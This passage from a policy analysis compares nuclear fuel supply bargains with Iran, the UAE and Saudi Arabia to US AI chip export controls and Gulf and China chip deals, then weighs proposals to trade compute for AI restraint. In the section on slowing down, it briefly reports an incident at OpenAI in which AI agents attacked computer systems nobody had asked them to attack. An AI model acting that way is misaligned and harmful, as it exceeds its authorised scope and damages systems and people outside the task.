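The IAEA opened a fuel bank in Kazakhstan in 2017 and stocked it in 2019. The bank holds up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough to run a large reactor for about three years. A country can buy from it if exceptional circumstances have interrupted its supply and it cannot find fuel on the market. The country must accept safeguards on all its nuclear material and have no unresolved safeguards dispute with the IAEA, but it does not have to give up enrichment.

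The bank provides modest insurance. It could help a country that has kept its promises but fallen out with a supplier, which would make a promise of continued supply more believable. It offers little to a country with twenty reactors, and nothing to one that the IAEA suspects of cheating. Governments in dispute with the agency are also the most likely to fear a cut-off, so the bank excludes some of the countries that suppliers would most like to dissuade from enriching uranium.

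### The offers to Iran

Iran has refused to accept foreign fuel in place of its own enrichment while very different governments held power in the United States. In the mid-2000s, Russia proposed that Iran give up enrichment at home and take part in a joint company that would enrich uranium in Russia. The Arms Control Association linked Iran's reluctance to its experience with Eurodif, a French-led enrichment company in which the Shah had bought a share. Iran cancelled its purchases after the revolution, and when it later asked for its share of the enriched uranium, France refused to deliver it.

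Iranian negotiators have said that foreign suppliers might cut them off for political reasons, and that even Russia was unreliable. Robert Einhorn, a former American official, found this unconvincing, because Russia had built Iran's Bushehr power station and insisted on exempting it from United Nations sanctions. A commentator for IPS News replied that Russia had repeatedly broken its contract for Bushehr. Both points bear on how Iran viewed a fuel promise, since a supplier can complete a reactor and still use delays to pressure its customer.

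In 2006 and 2008 the United States, Russia, China and three European countries offered Iran reactors and a guaranteed fuel supply if it suspended enrichment, but Iran kept enriching. Under a smaller proposal in October 2009, Iran would send about 1,200 kg of low-enriched uranium abroad and receive fuel for its research reactor in Tehran, which makes medical isotopes. The Carnegie Endowment warned at the time that the exchange could strengthen Iran's case for making such fuel itself, but thought it could also set a useful precedent for processing Iranian uranium abroad.

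Iran wanted to exchange the uranium for the fuel simultaneously and on its own territory. The other governments refused, and the plan collapsed. In February 2010 Iran began enriching uranium to almost 20%, the level its reactor needed. Some Iranian officials later indicated that they would stop if they received the fuel, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Nuclear Brief*. The 2015 agreement succeeded where these offers had failed partly because it let Iran keep enriching uranium to up to 3.67%.

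The United States made another offer of fuel in February 2026. Its envoy, Steve Witkoff, said the Americans proposed "10 years of no enrichment whatsoever" and would pay for Iran's fuel (Iran International, *US envoy says Iran began nuclear talks insisting on ‘inalienable right’*). The White House said the offer also included an end to sanctions and American investment in a joint civil programme if Iran dismantled its enrichment plants (Iran International, *Washington says Tehran rejected offer of nuclear cooperation before strikes*, 2026). Iran rejected the offer. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, two days after the last round of talks.

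Witkoff concluded from Iran's refusal of free fuel that it wanted enrichment for weapons. Davenport (2026) argues in *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran* that he misread the refusal. Iran has long treated enrichment as a matter of sovereignty, and Witkoff said its negotiators called the offer "an assault on our dignity". Iran also had reason to doubt that the fuel would arrive. The United States had left the 2015 agreement while Iran was complying, and had joined Israeli strikes on Iran in June 2025 while talks were under way.

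To supply the fuel it offered, the United States would also have needed a nuclear cooperation agreement, which Congress could block. Davenport sees no sign that Witkoff raised this problem or explained how the United States would guarantee delivery. Iran proposed to stop enriching uranium for several years and then resume on a scale matched to planned research reactors, enriching up to 20% in as many as 30 groups of advanced centrifuges. Davenport accepts that this was too permissive to prevent a weapons programme, but regards it as an opening bid.

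Iran's refusal does not by itself show what it wanted. In the leverage model, a buyer turns down an offer either because it values the forbidden activity highly or because it doubts the supplier's promise. A government planning a bomb would have refused free fuel, but so might one that wanted only reactor fuel and expected to be cut off again. Iran had seven or eight years' supply of fuel for its Tehran reactor, which Witkoff thought suspicious. Davenport thinks Iran may have kept that much partly because it had trouble obtaining fuel in the past.

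By November 2026 the war had become a standoff. Iran's security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, said the country would not send "a single atom" of its enriched uranium abroad, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026). Before the 2025 strikes Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, and inspectors have been unable to determine how much survived or where it is.

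### The Emirates and Saudi Arabia

In its 2009 cooperation agreement with the United States, the United Arab Emirates promised not to carry out enrichment or reprocessing on its own territory, a promise Iran refused to make. American officials came to call these terms the "gold standard", and Taiwan later accepted them as well.

The Emirates gave up little that they wanted at the time. They had no enrichment plant and had already announced in 2008 that they would not build one. They wanted electricity and wanted to reassure other countries about their intentions. The agreement made a voluntary policy legally binding, which is a gain for a supplier, but it is weak evidence that fuel can dissuade a government that wants to enrich. By 2012 the Obama administration was deciding case by case whether to ask other countries for the same promise.

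Saudi Arabia resisted those terms for more than a decade. It intends to develop the whole fuel cycle, and its crown prince said in 2018 that the kingdom would seek a bomb if Iran built one. War on the Rocks notes that American officials found it hard to persuade a long-standing partner to accept restrictions that other countries had avoided. Saudi Arabia could also negotiate with several sellers, and it has sought bids for its first two power reactors from Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies.

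The United States and Saudi Arabia signed an agreement in July 2026 that contains neither of the main promises Washington had sought. According to the Arms Control Association, Saudi Arabia does not have to renounce enrichment or adopt the Additional Protocol, which would let inspectors look for secret facilities. IAEA inspectors will have short-notice access only to sites where the two countries cooperate, not to facilities Saudi Arabia builds without American help.

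Enrichment in Saudi Arabia could begin only after a two-year joint study and a further written agreement. The limit would then be 5%, or 20% after another study. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that the United States keeps some control because Saudi Arabia may not reprocess used fuel or alter sensitive material without American approval. Press reports describe a possible "black box" plant that Americans would run without showing Saudi staff the technology. The published agreement does not mention it, although two confidential letters may.

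If the study goes against an American-built plant, Saudi Arabia could reportedly enrich uranium alone or with another supplier after ten years. The restraint would then only delay enrichment, though the delay might be useful. But a plant built then might face weaker inspections than one built with American help. The United States has never before transferred enrichment technology to a country without nuclear weapons.

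Defenders of the agreement say that Russia or China would otherwise supply Saudi Arabia on easier terms. The Arms Control Association doubts this because both belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Under the group's guidelines, members should require the Additional Protocol or a comparable arrangement before selling enrichment technology. Neither country has yet sold such technology to Saudi Arabia. Russia also has a commercial reason not to help customers make their own fuel, since it prefers to supply the reactors it sells for as long as they run. But the guidelines are not binding, and an American exception would make it easier for others to ignore them.

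After the U.S.-Saudi nuclear agreement was signed, President Trump said it depended on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel. The text contains no such condition. The administration sent the agreement to Congress in August, and on 3 December AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) expected it to take effect later that month. The Democrats won both houses in November's elections and could still obstruct its implementation. Saudi Arabia therefore has reason to wonder whether the promised cooperation will arrive and whether it will come with new demands.

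The Emirati and Saudi agreements differ partly because Saudi Arabia wanted enrichment more than the Emirates did, and partly because the Trump administration wanted contracts for American companies and dropped demands that earlier governments had maintained. America's lost share of the fuel market does not fully explain the difference, since the United States had already lost much of that share by 2009, when the Emirates signed. In November 2025 the administration also ended American opposition to enrichment in South Korea, where the United States had stopped a reprocessing plant fifty years earlier.

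The Saudi terms may also affect promises that the United States has already obtained. The Emirates' agreement entitles them to ask for new terms if another Middle Eastern country without nuclear weapons receives better ones. If the Saudi terms allow uranium enrichment, the Emirates could ask for the same.

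## What the United States has obtained with chip controls

The United States has restricted exports of AI chips since 2022, but its purpose has changed several times. It first denied chips to China, then used some chips to bargain in a dispute over tariffs and minerals. It offered chips to other countries on conditions meant mainly to keep the chips and their owners away from China. The United States gained help from allies and promises of investment through these policies, and Gulf companies partly distanced themselves from China. No buyer in a publicly known bargain accepted a limit on how capable its AI could become.

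### Denial from 2022

The Commerce Department's rules of October 2022 required a licence to sell China any chip that exceeded set limits on processing speed and how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Officials were to refuse most applications. The rules also covered machines for making advanced chips, and barred Americans from helping Chinese factories make such chips. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies.

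The chip controls included no conditions China could meet to have them lifted, so China had no reason to offer anything. In the leverage model, the chance that compliance brings supply (q) was close to zero.

Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its leading chips that exchanged data slowly enough to stay under the limit. The department tightened the limits in October 2023, and Nvidia then designed the H20. The H20 is much slower at arithmetic than the H100 but has faster memory, which suits it to running models that are already trained. As a result, Nvidia usually had a chip it could sell in China, and it had good reason to lobby over each new limit.

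The United States needed help from allies to control chipmaking machines. The Dutch government had withheld licences for ASML's EUV machines since 2019, under American pressure. In January 2023 the Netherlands and Japan agreed to further controls. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of equipment that July, and the Netherlands began requiring them for the more advanced immersion DUV machines in September. These new Dutch and Japanese controls were the main change in conduct that the United States obtained in the first year of its own controls.

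Chinese chipmakers used the delay in the controls to buy chipmaking machines. China accounted for 49% of ASML's revenue from machine sales in the first quarter of 2024. Those machines still work, though they need servicing, so the delay permanently reduced what the controls could achieve.

### The diffusion framework

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which set terms for chip sales worldwide. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the rule's three groups of countries.

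| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 close allies and chip producers, such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan | No limit |
| 2 | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates | About 50,000 H100s per country through 2027, and more for approved companies |
| 3 | Countries under American arms embargoes, such as China, Russia and Iran | Almost none |

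A buyer in a Tier 2 country could also import up to 1,699 H100-equivalents without a licence, outside the national cap. A company from such a country could apply for approval to install far more, with a limit of about 100,000 at the end of 2025 that rose to 270,000 a year later and 320,000 the year after that. To get approval, it had to meet strict security requirements and show that it was removing China from its supply chain. The United States "strongly encouraged" the company's government to give assurances first.

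Large American cloud companies could get a general authorisation to build abroad. They had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States and three-quarters in Tier 1 countries, with no more than 7% in any one Tier 2 country. They also had to meet 19 requirements, including reporting installations, vetting staff, protecting model weights from theft and notifying the authorities before training an advanced model.

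The AI Diffusion Framework was the closest the United States has come to an official policy of supplying compute on conditions. The terms were public, and a company that met them could have several times as many chips as one that did not. The framework also touched on the training of AI models, which later chip deals have mostly ignored. But a Tier 2 country could earn only more chips, not equal standing, through good conduct, because the framework's stated objective, as CSIS describes it, was to keep these countries at least a generation behind the frontier, which the rule put at 10^26 FLOP.

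The national cap alone would not have kept countries below that level. At the working speed assumed earlier, 50,000 H100s could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about 58 days, while a buyer with 1,699 would need nearly five years. The framework therefore relied on splitting each country's chips among many owners, and on rules about where companies could train models and keep the weights.

CSIS also found a loophole in those rules. They controlled the weights of advanced models trained on American chips unless the developer published them, so a company that disliked the restrictions had a reason to publish its weights, which could have spread the AI capabilities the rules were meant to contain.

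The study's broader, political objection is that governments that had accepted controls aimed at China would see the same controls applied to themselves, and some might build a modest AI industry independent of both China and the United States. Malaysia had the most to lose because its data-centre capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3.5 gigawatts in 2027. ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, was expected to lease more than 600 megawatts of that.

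The national cap limited total performance, so it would allow fewer chips as each chip became more powerful. CSIS adds that the cap would shrink from 50,000 H100s to about 13,000 of the newer GB300s, each of which has nearly the performance of four H100s. A country at a fixed cap would keep the same total performance but fall behind as others added chips. An American government could have raised caps for countries that cooperated, which would have given it something new to offer each year.

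The framework was never tested, because on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework and not enforce it. The administration objected to the burden on companies and to treating dozens of friendly countries as second-class. Governments that had spent four months preparing to meet the American terms learned that a new administration could withdraw them.

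### Chips for the Gulf

The United States had already used chips to separate one important buyer from China. G42 is an Emirati AI company chaired by the country's national security adviser. Under American pressure, it sold its stakes in Chinese companies and began replacing its Huawei equipment. In April 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, with assurances to the American and Emirati governments about security and the responsible use of AI. The assurances on AI were general and did not limit what G42 could train, but the break with China was costly, and G42 completed much of it before most of the chips arrived.

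The Trump administration offered many more chips. When the president visited the Gulf in May 2025, Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies. The Emirates promised to prevent diversion of the chips and to invest in American data centres at least as large as those they built at home. In Saudi Arabia, the state-owned company Humain announced a first purchase of 18,000 GB300s and plans for several hundred thousand chips over five years.

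Actual approvals were slower and smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, subject to security and reporting requirements. By CSIS's conversion, each company's allowance equals about 130,000 H100s, more than twice the basic national cap under the diffusion framework.

More is publicly known about what the two countries may buy than about what has arrived. Microsoft reported that by late 2025 it had the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the Emirates and licences for the equivalent of 60,400 more, together equal to roughly 26,000 H100s. The largest project is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster on a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. Its first 200 megawatts should start operating in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*, published in late October. That is enough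 to power perhaps 80,000 to 100,000 GB300s.

In July 2026 the United States removed the licence requirement for the Emirati government, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and American companies operating in the United Arab Emirates. The Commerce Department cited decades of joint work against Iran, Emirati help in the war that began that February, trade, and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States (Freifeld 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* describes the change as a reward.

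Rewarding past help can encourage future help, but it leaves the United States with less to bargain with. If a buyer no longer needs a licence for each order, the supplier has fewer occasions to check its conduct, although the department could restore the requirement. *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026) reports one remaining condition, that G42 must become an American company within nine months. If that brings G42's data centres under American law, the United States could give orders about chips already delivered, which an exporter normally cannot do.

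Critics cited by Mattone fear that G42 will rent its computing power to China. The November 2026 rule on remote access addresses part of that risk. The Gulf's AI plans depend on Nvidia, and Hancock (2026), in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*, describes them as a huge bet on the company. The United States has used that dependence to secure investment and the Gulf states' alignment against China and Iran, but not to limit what they do with AI.

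### The exchange with China

| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Stops sales of the H20 | Requires licences to export seven rare earths and magnets made from them |
| May to July 2025 | Stops, then restores, sales of chip-design software; promises H20 licences | Lets more rare earths out |
| August 2025 | Agrees to take 15% of H20 revenue | Discourages companies from buying H20s |
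| September to October 2025 | Extends its blacklist to subsidiaries | Announces much wider rare-earth controls |
| 30 October 2025 | Suspends the subsidiary rule and lowers tariffs | Suspends the wider controls and resumes soybean purchases |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Allows sales of the H200, with a 25% charge | Restricts imports |
| November 2026 | Limits remote access to chips | Threatens countermeasures |

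Stopping the H20 was expensive for Nvidia. It had sold $4.6 billion worth in the quarter that ended in April 2025, and it took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. Rare earths, which go into the strong magnets in electric motors, were a more urgent problem for the government. China dominates their processing, and it imposed the licences two days after President Trump announced sweeping new tariffs. The shortage threatened factory production in the United States and Europe (Ganglani, 2026, *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*), and Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week.

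In late May the United States stopped American companies from selling China the software used to design chips. It lifted the ban about six weeks later as part of an agreement to restart rare-earth shipments. In July it also told Nvidia that it would license sales of its H20 chip to China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said, "we put that in the trade deal with the magnets." The United States had begun to bargain with access to chips and chip technology, but mainly to regain the rare-earth supply it had until April.

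In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from the chips it licensed for China. The deal required nothing of the buyers. Chinese regulators had meanwhile summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had functions for tracking it or shutting it down, citing proposals in Congress for location tracking. Nvidia denied that it did. Chinese officials discouraged purchases, and H20 sales were only about $50 million in the quarter to October. The episode shows a difficulty with conditional supply, because the features that would let a supplier check a buyer's promises also make the buyer more reluctant to use the chips.

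The H200 was a bigger concession because it is about six times as fast as the H20 and has more memory than the H100. Trump announced in December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy it, and in January the Commerce Department began reviewing applications one by one. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains that the chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, were shipped to China through the United States so that the government could charge a 25% tariff.

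By May the United States had approved ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy Nvidia's H200 chips. Deliveries were still negligible in mid-July, according to Li (2026), *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*. In August China let in the first chips under its own case-by-case import licences. The United States was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

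By early November, about 600,000 H200s were held in Hong Kong pending Chinese import approval, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Officials reportedly planned to approve fewer than 200,000 in total, for training models, and wanted companies to run the models on Chinese chips.

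The companies themselves clearly wanted more chips. An eight-chip H200 server cost over 6 million yuan in China by the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier. The leverage model treats the buyer as one decision-maker, but here the companies and the government value the chips differently. ByteDance compares an H200 with the next-best chip it can get, while the government also considers that buying H200s gives the United States something to withhold later. The advantage of the supply over the best alternative, v − a, may therefore be small for the government even when Chinese companies will pay triple.

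On 17 November Nvidia said it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the previous quarter and was no longer shipping any. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the company gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

### When the buyer has a chokepoint too

China's rare-earth controls increase the harm the United States, as the chip supplier, would suffer if it cut China off, which makes its threats to do so less believable. In the earlier example, if the threat of retaliation halves the chance of a cut-off from 0.8 to 0.4, the supplier's leverage falls from 70 to 30, even though the chips are as valuable as before.

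China's threat also takes effect sooner. A car factory that can't get new magnets uses up its stock in weeks and then stops, while a data centre that can't get new chips keeps working but falls behind its rivals. China therefore has the advantage in a dispute that lasts a few months. Over several years the advantage may move to the United States, especially if other countries build their own rare-earth plants.

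The events of autumn 2025 fit this account. When the United States extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it, China responded with controls that would have covered foreign products containing traces of its rare earths. Both governments then suspended these measures for a year, only a month after the American rule took effect. None of the countries that the United States pressed over nuclear plants in the 1970s could retaliate against American factories in this way.

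Neither side has delivered everything it promised. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that rare-earth shipments in November 2026 were still far below their level before the trade war. A former Chinese foreign ministry official told AsiaOne that the Chinese had learned a lesson and that "they won't fulfil their side of a promise all at once." Holding back deliveries protects China's leverage, just as filling chip orders in stages would protect a chip supplier's.

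### Shenzhen and AI safety

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, their third meeting of the year, and neither obtained much in public. They had already extended the truce to 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). The American rule on remote access took effect the day they met. Trump wanted larger Chinese purchases of farm goods, easier access to rare earths and the release of two detained Americans. China wanted an end to the new chip restrictions and restated its demands on Taiwan.

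BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports the agreement but does not say what the guardrails would require. In its summary of the talks, China promised more cooperation on AI but did not mention chip controls. The two leaders had agreed in September to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) notes that the September meeting began a bilateral dialogue on AI but left competition over technology unresolved.

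No public evidence suggests that China gave any of this in exchange for chips. China made a firmer commitment earlier, in November 2024, when Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Biden was denying China chips at the time and offered none in return. Two governments can evidently agree on some AI risks because both fear them, without either offering the other something in return.

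Pressure on chips may still have helped bring China into talks. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, quoted in China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026), said that China needed to stop the "spiral of additional export controls" and should negotiate with friendlier members of Trump's team. That need would explain China's interest in good relations generally, but it is weaker evidence that China would accept inspections or limits on training, which would be much larger concessions than a dialogue.

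### Three views of selling to China

*Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner, CSIS, 2026) concludes that controls can delay China but cannot secure a lasting American lead. It recommends combining targeted restrictions with sustained investment in American innovation. If this is right, American control of chips gives the most bargaining power now and less each year, though the delay could leave time to negotiate an agreement.

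Supporters of chip sales to China argue that they keep the country dependent on American technology. Lutnick said in July 2025 that the United States should sell enough for Chinese developers to get "addicted" to it. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country". Dependence could create leverage, and ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent reportedly ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia product in autumn 2026, which suggests that the dependence exists. But the Chinese government understands this argument too. It can get the chips it needs for training and still keep the dependence from growing by limiting imports and steering everyday work to Chinese chips.

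Bonnie Jenkins, a former under secretary of state for arms control, argues in *Selling Our Way to National Insecurity* (2026), written with The Steady State, that chip sales give the advantage away. The quantities involved make this a serious concern. An H200 has about the same processing speed as an H100, so the H200s in Hong Kong would have added roughly 30% to China's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimates. China's own import policy is a major reason they have been kept out.

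Jenkins also worries about other suppliers. Export controls work best when several countries apply them, and allies will ask whether Washington puts security or money first. The question is awkward for the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies lost Chinese sales at American request while Nvidia got permission to sell the H200.

The United States could sell chips to China on condition that China takes some action on AI in return, and stop selling if it does not. This option matters for arms control, but the arguments for and against sales both leave it out. The United States attached a few conditions to the H200 licences, mostly to keep the chips from military users, but its main demand was the 25% charge. That charge is a one-off payment from a US exporter and does little to give the government lasting leverage over China.

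### Revenue, politics and belief

The charge may have weakened American threats. A 25% tariff on $2.4 billion of quarterly sales would bring in about $600 million, which gives the Treasury, as well as Nvidia, a reason to want sales to continue. Companies can also change policy directly. The H200 decision followed months of lobbying by Huang. Chinese officials could therefore reasonably doubt that the United States would cut off sales over a disputed inspection or an unreported training run.

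American promises have lost more credibility. Between April 2025 and November 2026, the United States banned H20 sales to China, allowed them, allowed sales of the better H200, and then tightened its rules again while Nvidia stopped shipping. Trade negotiations drove some of these changes, and the latest followed the Megaspeed scandal, which led Huang to resign. None of the changes was caused by anything China had done about AI safety.

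To a buyer, this looks like the behavior of the model's erratic supplier, whose leverage is near zero. Nvidia seems to have reached a similar conclusion about the market. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes its new chair, Harvey Jones, as saying that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace".

In the 1970s, unpredictable American terms drove uranium enrichment customers to France and the Soviet Union. China has fewer alternative chip suppliers today, but it can invest in its own large chip industry.

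### The defence bill

Congress is now trying to take some of these decisions away from the president. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that lawmakers moved in July 2026 to put three chip measures into the annual defence bill, and that China denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), the last senator whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December.

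A senior House Republican released the text of a defense bill on 8 December, and the House could vote on it that week. According to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026), the bill would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips and require companies to track their chips. It includes a softened version of the MATCH Act, which would press allies to restrict more chipmaking equipment. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, said the bill would also ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access.

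The ban would make denial more believable, because neither Nvidia nor the president could easily bargain it away. It would also stop the president from offering China Blackwell chips in exchange for any concession, including one on AI safety, until the 18 months had passed. Faisal notes that the older H200 could still go to China case by case, so the United States would be left to bargain with the chip that China has been keeping in Hong Kong.

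## Agreements that would trade compute for restraint

No chip deal so far has required a buyer to limit how capable its AI could become, but several proposals would. They differ over what could lead a government to accept such a limit: access to chips it cannot get elsewhere, the threat of losing them, or its own fear of what unrestrained AI might do.

### Proposals built on the supply of chips

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement under which countries would export large quantities of the best AI chips only to states that follow the safeguards of a new International AI Agency. He modelled it on the paragraph of the NPT that bars members from selling nuclear material to states without safeguards. To qualify, a state would have to regulate the training of the most advanced models on its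 territory and track its chips. The agency would shape the safeguards and monitor compliance. A state that broke them could not import more of these chips until it complied again.

The agreement would not affect most trade. Belfield cites an estimate that the chips it covers make up less than 1% of all high-end chips and fewer than one in 400,000 chips of any kind. A state that refused to join would still have phones, cars and ordinary computers, so the pressure on it would depend on how much it valued advanced AI.

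Belfield expects the supplier countries to take part for their own protection. If they regulate their AI companies, they will not want a "compute haven" elsewhere to sell unregulated computing, much as governments resent tax havens. That gives them a reason to refuse even profitable sales, which makes their threat to withhold compute more believable.

Belfield argues that the agreement would be less hostile to China than a ban because it gives China a way to get chips again. But he also expects the agency to consist of American allies, because of the rivalry between the US and China, China's objections to export controls and fears of Chinese espionage. China could then regain access only by satisfying an agency in which it had no say.

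Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024), a Lawfare essay whose title recalls Atoms for Peace, proposes more obligations for suppliers. Members would regulate their own most advanced AI and share the benefits of safe systems widely, especially with countries that would otherwise gain little. They would also coordinate to stop non-members from undercutting these commitments, through measures such as export controls on chips. The shared benefits could include access to AI models run in members' own data centres, which a supplier can cut off at any time, as it can with rented compute.

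*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares AI chips with uranium but proposes very little trade of compute for restraint. To deny advanced chips to terrorists and "small pariah states", governments would monitor shipments, keep inventories of the chips and check their locations. This part of the plan offers those buyers nothing in return.

For rival great powers, Hendrycks and colleagues rely on a different threat. They argue that any state that bids for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project through cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The threat would still work after China learned to make its own chips, but it could also start a war. A government would have reason to comply only if it believed that restraint would spare its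 data centres.

### Proposals to slow down

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development of the most advanced AI. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026): AI has begun to help build its successors faster, and in an incident at OpenAI a group of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk of disaster.

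Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic has promised to do this regardless of what other companies decide. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

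The proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) leaves chips out of the offer to China. Its final step is to work with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Biden's adviser Jake Sullivan similarly told The Wire China (*Walling Off China*, 2025) that strong chip controls "should not be up for negotiation". In the leverage model, q stays near zero for chips whatever China does. China would gain only slower American development, and the controls would continue to limit its compute.

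Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten throttling to bring about a mutual deal. The problem they identify is serious because an agreement that slowed both countries equally could preserve whatever lead the United States had at signing.

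Washington could tighten or relax limits on China's access to chips and rented computing by degrees, tying each change to something China did. But a threat to cut supply works only if China still gets enough to care about losing it. The remote-access rule of November 2026 began to close one of the largest remaining sources before the United States had asked for anything in return. Washington can still offer to loosen that rule, so its bargaining power now depends more on China believing its promises than its threats.

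In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, says the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland thinks that making advanced AI safe will require many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, so the United States probably cannot do it alone. Under this plan, the United States would resume development only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race. It would then go as slowly as it could without losing, and try to slow China down.

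Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. An American pause would shrink the US lead if China used the time to catch up, but that risk would also make the pause a convincing signal. Threatening China first might make a cut-off more believable but a promise of relief less believable, a dilemma that Pauly found in other cases of coercion.

### Restraint without a trade

Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is already the rational choice for both countries. Their *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) adds that governments can constrain the development of such AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. If both claims are right, the United States would not need to offer China chips in exchange for restraint. Each government would mainly need to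 convince the other that it was restraining its own development.

Boris Babic and Brian Wong, in Fortune (2026), compare AI competition to a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. Both do better by hunting the stag together, but a hunter who expects the other to leave should go after a rabbit. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, similarly argues that restraint in AI is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too.

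A small example shows how much confidence that might take. The numbers are illustrative and give the value of each outcome to one country.

| | Rival restrains itself | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country restrains itself | 4 | 0 |
| Country races | 3 | 2 |

If r is the chance that the rival restrains itself, restraint is worth 4r to the country, and racing is worth 3r + 2(1 − r), or r + 2. Restraint is better when r is above two-thirds. If the country would also lose its chip supply by racing, and that loss lowers both figures in the bottom row by 1, racing is worth r + 1 and restraint is better when r is above one-third. Leverage over chips could therefore make an agreement possible between governments that trust each other too little to restrain themselves without that leverage.

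The result depends heavily on what a country gains by racing alone. If that gain is 5, because the winner could dominate its rival, then racing is better at any level of confidence. Restraint could be better only if a cut-off would reduce the country's payoff by more than 1. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is self-defeating, which would make the gain from racing alone smaller than it looks. Hendrycks and colleagues think the gain could be enormous but that sabotage would keep anyone from getting it. Governments that doubt both arguments will want to race.

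The two governments have shown little sign of agreeing with Martin and Kelly. Leicht and Singer (2026) report in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's proposal as "fearmongering", and that President Trump also indicated he was not interested in pacing. In *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, García Herrero (2026) concluded from the September summit that neither country intended to slow down. Singer thinks China's position could change if its own companies saw signs of catastrophic risk in their models.

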